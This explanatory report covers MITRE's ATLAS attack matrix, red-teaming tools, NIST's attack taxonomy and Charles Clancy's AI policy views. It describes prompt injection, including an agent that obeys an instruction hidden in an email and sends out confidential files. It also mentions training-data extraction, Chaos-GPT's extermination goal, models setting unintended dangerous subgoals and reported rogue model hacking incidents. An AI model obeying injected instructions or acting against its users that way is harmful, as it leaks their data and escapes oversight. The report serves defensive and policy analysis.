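There is little public evidence that this has happened. MITRE doesn't appear to have published the number of reports it has received. The dashboard that Liaghati and Baker showed in December 2024 was only a concept. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, list the second phase's results as more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, but give no figure for incident reports. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still included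 sharing incident information among its areas for future work. ("SI" is NIST's new abbreviation for super intelligence, which it now uses where it used to write AI.)

The project has sped up the analysis of public incidents. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) examined incidents reported by the security community that involved OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act across a user's systems without constant supervision. MITRE's staff matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and identified mitigations. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that they also looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because a defense against one of them could interrupt several attacks.

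### Grading the evidence for each technique

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence for it:

- Feasible: it has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can now filter the matrix by these grades, which partly solves the problem of mixed evidence. For example, a hospital with a small security budget can start with techniques that criminals have used.

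The grades don't measure how often a technique is used. One real incident is enough to make a technique "realized," so a method that thieves used once has the same grade as one they use every day. A low grade isn't a reason to ignore a technique. Researchers have recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in queries, according to Colter and colleagues. Criminals could quickly adopt an attack that cheap.

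### Rehearsing the attacks

Defenders can also use ATLAS to plan red teaming. Liaghati advises looking for risks throughout a system's life, as MITRE's assurance process does. MITRE similarly argued for continuous AI red teaming in July 2024, and in April 2025 it published SAFE-AI, a framework for turning threats into security checks.

Some of this work can be automated. In 2023 Liaghati's team and Microsoft released Arsenal, an add-on for Caldera, MITRE's attack-rehearsal software. It lets security staff practice attacks on machine learning systems without a deep background in the subject. A Microsoft manager told Eidson that the company had automated parts of ATLAS to assess its critical AI systems continuously, and that this gave it a better view of their security.

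By May 2026, Secure AI had also written playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe early scenarios that target an organization's chatbot with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Users can choose which model to test. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera.

Such tests could provide evidence that case studies can't provide. A team could run the same attack on a chatbot a hundred times with a certain mitigation and a hundred times without it, then compare the success rates. Cunningham and Dotter don't report any such results. For now, a mitigation's listing in ATLAS means that informed people expect it to help, not that anyone has measured how much it helps.

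### Why case studies can't give a rate

A collection of incidents is of little use for estimating risk unless we also know how many systems were not attacked. Suppose ATLAS had ten case studies about chatbots and one about medical scanners. Chatbots might be ten times as likely to be attacked, or there might be ten times as many of them, or hospitals might be less willing to report attacks.

Other people who collect AI incidents have the same problem. Sean McGregor runs the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection with thousands of reports. In a summary of his May 2026 workshop talk, published in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), he wrote that incidents in isolation "offer little insight into the probability" that they will happen again. He called for better data collection and modeling.

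The reports can also lack detail. At the same workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity. She found that AI records often relied on second-hand accounts and lacked information about the systems involved. Her recommendations included a federal database with mandatory disclosure, and a way to submit reports confidentially. MITRE's scheme offers confidentiality, but reporting is voluntary.

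Mandatory reporting would still miss attacks that victims never notice, and companies might disagree over what counts as an incident. But it would reduce the largest bias in a voluntary scheme, which is that the organizations most willing to report may differ from the rest. ATLAS doesn't need complete data for its more modest purpose of warning others, since other tax offices can learn from one well-documented theft that their cameras need checking.

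### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's own draft guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, November 9, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also covers mitigations and has a glossary. It follows a March 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues.

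A security team trying to interrupt an attack needs to know its sequence of steps, which ATLAS records. In the Shanghai case, those steps run from buying photographs to sending invoices, and some had nothing to do with machine learning. The NIST draft is more useful to someone writing a standard, who needs terms that mean the same thing from one system to the next. Its approach would help a researcher ask what sort of attack the fake video was and how much the thieves had to know about the model.

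They also draw on different evidence. NIST (2026) based the draft on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, while ATLAS relies on incidents and realistic demonstrations. The draft may therefore include attacks that have never happened outside a laboratory, which helps with planning but not with deciding what to fix first. Classifying attacks doesn't show how often they happen, so the draft can't fill that gap in ATLAS.

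Both projects have recently turned to AI agents. NIST says its draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, and it has added a separate index for them. The public can comment until December 18, 2026, so the categories may still change.

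## What does Charles Clancy think government should do about AI risk?

Clancy wants existing regulators to oversee AI in the industries they know, people who misuse AI to face legal penalties, and the government to protect power, water and other infrastructure against faster attacks. He opposes a single AI regulator and limits on the computing power used to train models. He set out most of these positions in 2023. Since then, he and MITRE have said less about binding rules and more about federal research and adoption.

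Clancy started his career at the National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked mainly on wireless communications, and later taught cybersecurity at Virginia Tech. He joined MITRE in 2019 to run its intelligence programs. According to MITRE's *Charles Clancy, Ph.D*, he now leads the company's technical staff, internal research, laboratories and academic partnerships, so AI is only one of his subjects. He has co-founded five defense technology startups. His expertise is in telecommunications and cybersecurity, which may be why he treats AI risk largely as a security problem.

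### Three roles for AI, and a rule for each

Clancy sets out his views most fully in MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), which he wrote with Robbins, Eris, the AI scientist Lashon Booker and Katie Enos of MITRE's government relations team. They sort AI by the role it plays, because they think each role brings different risks and needs a different remedy.

**AI as a subsystem** is a model inside a larger engineered system, such as one that allocates capacity in a 5G network. An attacker could corrupt the model's training data or feed it deceptive inputs. The system's parts could also interact badly, which causes more accidents in complex software than the failure of any single part. The model would have to meet the same software requirements as the rest of the system, plus some specific to AI. Developers would have to write an assurance case before deployment.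 The industry's existing regulator would be in charge. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would extend its rules for medical software to cover AI.

**AI as human augmentation** lets a person do more. It can help a pathologist find cancer cells or a criminal write phishing emails. Clancy and his co-authors don't want to restrict this use in general. They would punish the person who does harm, with penalties that increase with the damage, and require systems to keep records of who did what and why. They admit that punishment comes too late to save an election from disinformation and that some offenders will stay anonymous, so they would also let outside watchdogs monitor trends almost in real time.

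**AI with agency** pursues a goal through steps it works out for itself. Auto-GPT, a 2023 example, used GPT-4 to split a task into smaller ones and carry them out online. Someone had already given a version called Chaos-GPT the goal of exterminating humanity. Clancy and his co-authors thought such systems were a less likely danger in the near term than people misusing AI. They argued that an agent has to attack through the same interfaces as a human hacker, so defenses against one should work against the other. They would therefore strengthen infrastructure and test it with automated red teaming. They would also fund research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and require safe settings for risky experiments, much like biosafety levels.

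They rejected two popular ideas, a single agency to license AI and limits on computing power. They thought the agency would duplicate the work of regulators who understand their own industries better. They argued that the limits would be very hard to enforce worldwide, would help adversaries if only some countries complied, and would matter less as AI needed less computing.

The last argument is the weakest and gives less reason for doubt than the enforcement problem. Their evidence for it is LoRA, a 2021 method for cheaply adapting an already trained model. LoRA doesn't remove the cost of training the original model, which they put at millions of dollars.

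### Do the categories still work for AI agents?

The categories no longer separate systems very well. An assistant like OpenClaw, the AI agent that MITRE analyzed for ATLAS, is software with an AI component, but it also extends what its user can do and acts by itself.

All three rules apply if an attacker hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys by sending out confidential files. Under the first rule, a regulator would ask whether the developer tested how the agent handles email. Under the second, prosecutors would look for someone to punish, but the user meant no harm and the attacker may be untraceable. Under the third, the file system's owner should have limited what any intruder could take. Because one incident can fall under all three rules, the framework now works better as a checklist than as a way of sorting systems.

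Agents also complicate the argument about shared interfaces. MITRE (2026) concluded that OpenClaw opened routes for attack that "traditional security models don't cover." The 2023 paper was about agents attacking infrastructure rather than attackers taking over agents, so this conclusion doesn't quite contradict it. But a hijacked agent may not need to break in, because somebody has already given it access.

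In a July 2023 Federal Times article he adapted from the paper, Clancy added that government should carefully regulate the interfaces where people deliberately connect AI to critical digital infrastructure. He also expected ransomware groups to start using agents soon.

His treatment of accidents in the same article is less convincing. He accepted that an AI system might set itself a dangerous subgoal that nobody intended, but he thought malicious people were at least as likely to give it one, and concluded that the same solutions would work for both. Stronger infrastructure would help in either case. Punishment would help less with accidents, because the threat of prison can't deter a model. A developer who didn't foresee the subgoal had no bad intention to give up, so penalties could at most make developers more careful.

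Accidents are also harder to dismiss now. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, referred in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents."

### China, research security and the shortage of cyber staff

Clancy worries more about hostile states than about runaway AI, to judge by his interview in ChinaTalk's *MITRE on National S&T Strategy*, apparently from early 2024. He said China was breaking into American infrastructure for strategic advantage but had not yet damaged it. He thought security companies were coping with these intrusions but not preparing for destructive Chinese attacks during a war over Taiwan. He thinks government must lead that research because companies have little commercial reason to plan for such a war. He had also testified to a House panel about protecting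 water systems, and in an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *US must ratchet up its response in pursuing hackers, MITRE CTO argues* (2024), he called for a stronger response to hackers.

Clancy favors the approach to research security in NSPM-33, a 2021 presidential memorandum, under which universities can involve foreign researchers in sensitive work but must report who they are. When he was at Virginia Tech, the FBI told him that foreign adversaries targeted him more than any other professor on campus. About once a week he reported an offer from a fully funded Chinese student or researcher to work in his laboratory for free, and he says investigators judged nearly all of them to be intelligence threats. But he also had many foreign students who had simply come for a better life, and he thinks American innovation depends on immigrants.

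Clancy favors using more AI to address the shortage of security staff. He estimated that the US had about a million cybersecurity jobs and that 35% to 40% of them were vacant. Higher salaries would mostly move the same people between employers, and even doubling the output of Virginia's universities would not have filled the state's gap. He concluded that automation was the only effective solution. In IT Brew's *MITRE pushes cyber-minded agencies to play in AI sandbox* (October 2024), he said that AI agents might give small companies their first cyber analysts.

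Clancy's workforce plan makes sense for routine jobs such as reading logs. But an agent that defends a network needs wide access to it, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets that access too. The plan therefore depends on the assurance work he recommends elsewhere.

### From one laboratory to a national network

Clancy told ChinaTalk that assurance was one part of AI that investors and industry were neglecting, which made it a good place for federal money. When MITRE opened its assurance lab in March 2024, he said it "could serve as a blueprint for a national network of AI assurance facilities," MeriTalk reported.

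The idea soon became MITRE's official advice. In July 2024 MITRE published *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* for whoever won that year's presidential election. The memo has no named author, but it draws heavily on Clancy's 2023 paper. It calls for a network of labs "modeled after" MITRE's own and a National AI Center of Excellence to coordinate their work. It would also require agencies to follow MITRE's four-step assurance process and produce an AI Assurance Plan. The memo recommends that the new president issue an executive order within six months to require audit trails and make developers disclose their training data.

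In May 2025, MITRE (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI research plan. Clancy did have a hand in this one, since MITRE credits *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* to Michael Garris, Robbins, Eris, Enos and Clancy. The main proposals changed a good deal in two years:

| Subject | June 2023 | July 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators |
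| Assurance | Require assurance cases | Require AI Assurance Plans | Fund research on the four steps |
| Audit trails | Require them | Require them by executive order | Not mentioned |
| Alignment research | Fund it | Fund it | Not mentioned |
| Assurance labs | Not mentioned | A network modeled on MITRE's | A network of labs for different sectors |
| New research bodies | None | National AI Center of Excellence | Federal Frontier Labs |

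Some of the change comes from the request, which was for research ideas rather than rules. But MITRE had also answered a broader White House request that spring, on a national AI action plan. ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Responses to AI Action Plan RFI With 4 Recommendations* lists four themes in that response, none of which is regulation: public-private partnerships, easier adoption, securing American AI and building the workforce. MITRE probably adjusted its advice to an administration that wanted fewer rules, though it may also have changed its mind about what was most urgent.

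Clancy's tone changed in the same direction. When Rodriguez returned in July 2025, Clancy said he would help drive "AI adoption throughout the federal government" and deliver on the administration's vision, MITRE reported. Clancy doesn't seem to have made a major public statement on AI risk since. In July 2026, MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, called for organizing American science around specific national problems (Edwards, 2026, *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions*). Clancy had similarly complained to ChinaTalk that the country had lacked a big technological goal since the Apollo program.

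### Federal Frontier Labs and the Sandbox

Federal Frontier Labs would be partnerships between government, universities and AI companies. The companies would contribute general-purpose models, and the labs would adapt them or train specialized ones on government data that companies can't normally use. For example, a lab might train a model on military maintenance records to predict which parts will fail. The labs would focus on open science, defense and intelligence, and would also study alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

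MITRE cites its Federal AI Sandbox as an example of the computing they would need. The Sandbox gained its supercomputer, Judy, in October 2024. IT Brew reported that Judy could perform a quintillion operations a second and that MITRE wanted to test it on tasks such as tracking intrusions. The Sandbox also has smaller clusters for experiments and a collection of open-source models. By 2025, MITRE was offering the Sandbox for military command and control and for reducing fraud.

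The proposal covers security in more detail than safety. MITRE wants guarded data centers, vetted researchers, continuous red teaming of American AI infrastructure and closer monitoring of foreign AI programs. The proposal also includes testbeds to warn of growth in AI's intelligence and its "capacity for autonomous effects," but mainly so that the United States can outpace its adversaries. It has no plan for what the labs should do if one of their models behaves dangerously.

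### The government chose a different way to test frontier models

In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to examine the most capable models before release, whatever their eventual use, an approach Clancy's framework had not included. An executive order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design classified tests to identify these models. The NSA has the final say on which ones qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order gave no role to the Commerce Department center that already tested models for safety.

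The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the result licensing in all but name. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that in October the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or who could see them.

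These events show a gap in the 2023 framework. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous as soon as hackers can use it, before any hospital or airline has bought it and so before any industry regulator would be responsible for it. Clancy proposed punishing the hackers and strengthening their targets. But strengthening targets takes time, and early testing could give defenders a few extra weeks.

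His objection about enforcement still has some force, since American reviews don't bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The secrecy also conflicts with his call for transparency. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish the threshold of computing power or capability that triggers a review, so developers know whether to expect one. This would avoid some of Clancy's objections to regulating computing power, because the threshold wouldn't limit how much computing anyone could use.

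MITRE runs research centers for the Treasury and for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, so either department could ask MITRE to help with the testing. No public document appears to give MITRE a role.

### Would MITRE profit from its own advice?

If the government accepted all of MITRE's advice, MITRE would be a natural choice for much of the work. The assurance plans it wanted to make compulsory come from its own process, and the labs it proposed would be modeled on its own. It has suggested FFRDCs as catalysts for the national research projects and has described itself as already "advancing" Federal Frontier Labs. Nobody seems to have pressed MITRE publicly on this.

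MITRE replies that it can't lobby, has no shareholders, sells no products and doesn't compete with industry. MITRE (2025) told the White House that its staff work with "no political or commercial pressures." These limits matter because a company that sold testing software would have a reason to write the rules around its own product.

But "no commercial pressures" is too strong. The FFRDC conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover suppliers and their confidential information. They don't remove an organization's interest in getting more government work, and MITRE, though a nonprofit, still has to pay about 10,000 employees. Its staff may also sincerely prefer their own method because they know it best.

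There is also evidence that MITRE isn't simply recommending itself. The 2023 paper recommends leaving most of the work to existing regulators and companies, starting from NIST's framework. Others also want outside testing, including the Federation of American Scientists and the sponsors of a 2026 bill that would require independent audits of frontier systems. At MITRE's June 2024 summit, government panelists supported a national network of labs with FFRDCs in a "critical role." Their support is limited evidence, because MITRE chose the guests, kept reporters out and wrote the summary.

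Assurance work seems to be needed, and the doubt is mostly about who should do it and whether MITRE's method should be the standard. An agency could reduce that doubt by having another organization test MITRE's method against competing methods before making it mandatory.
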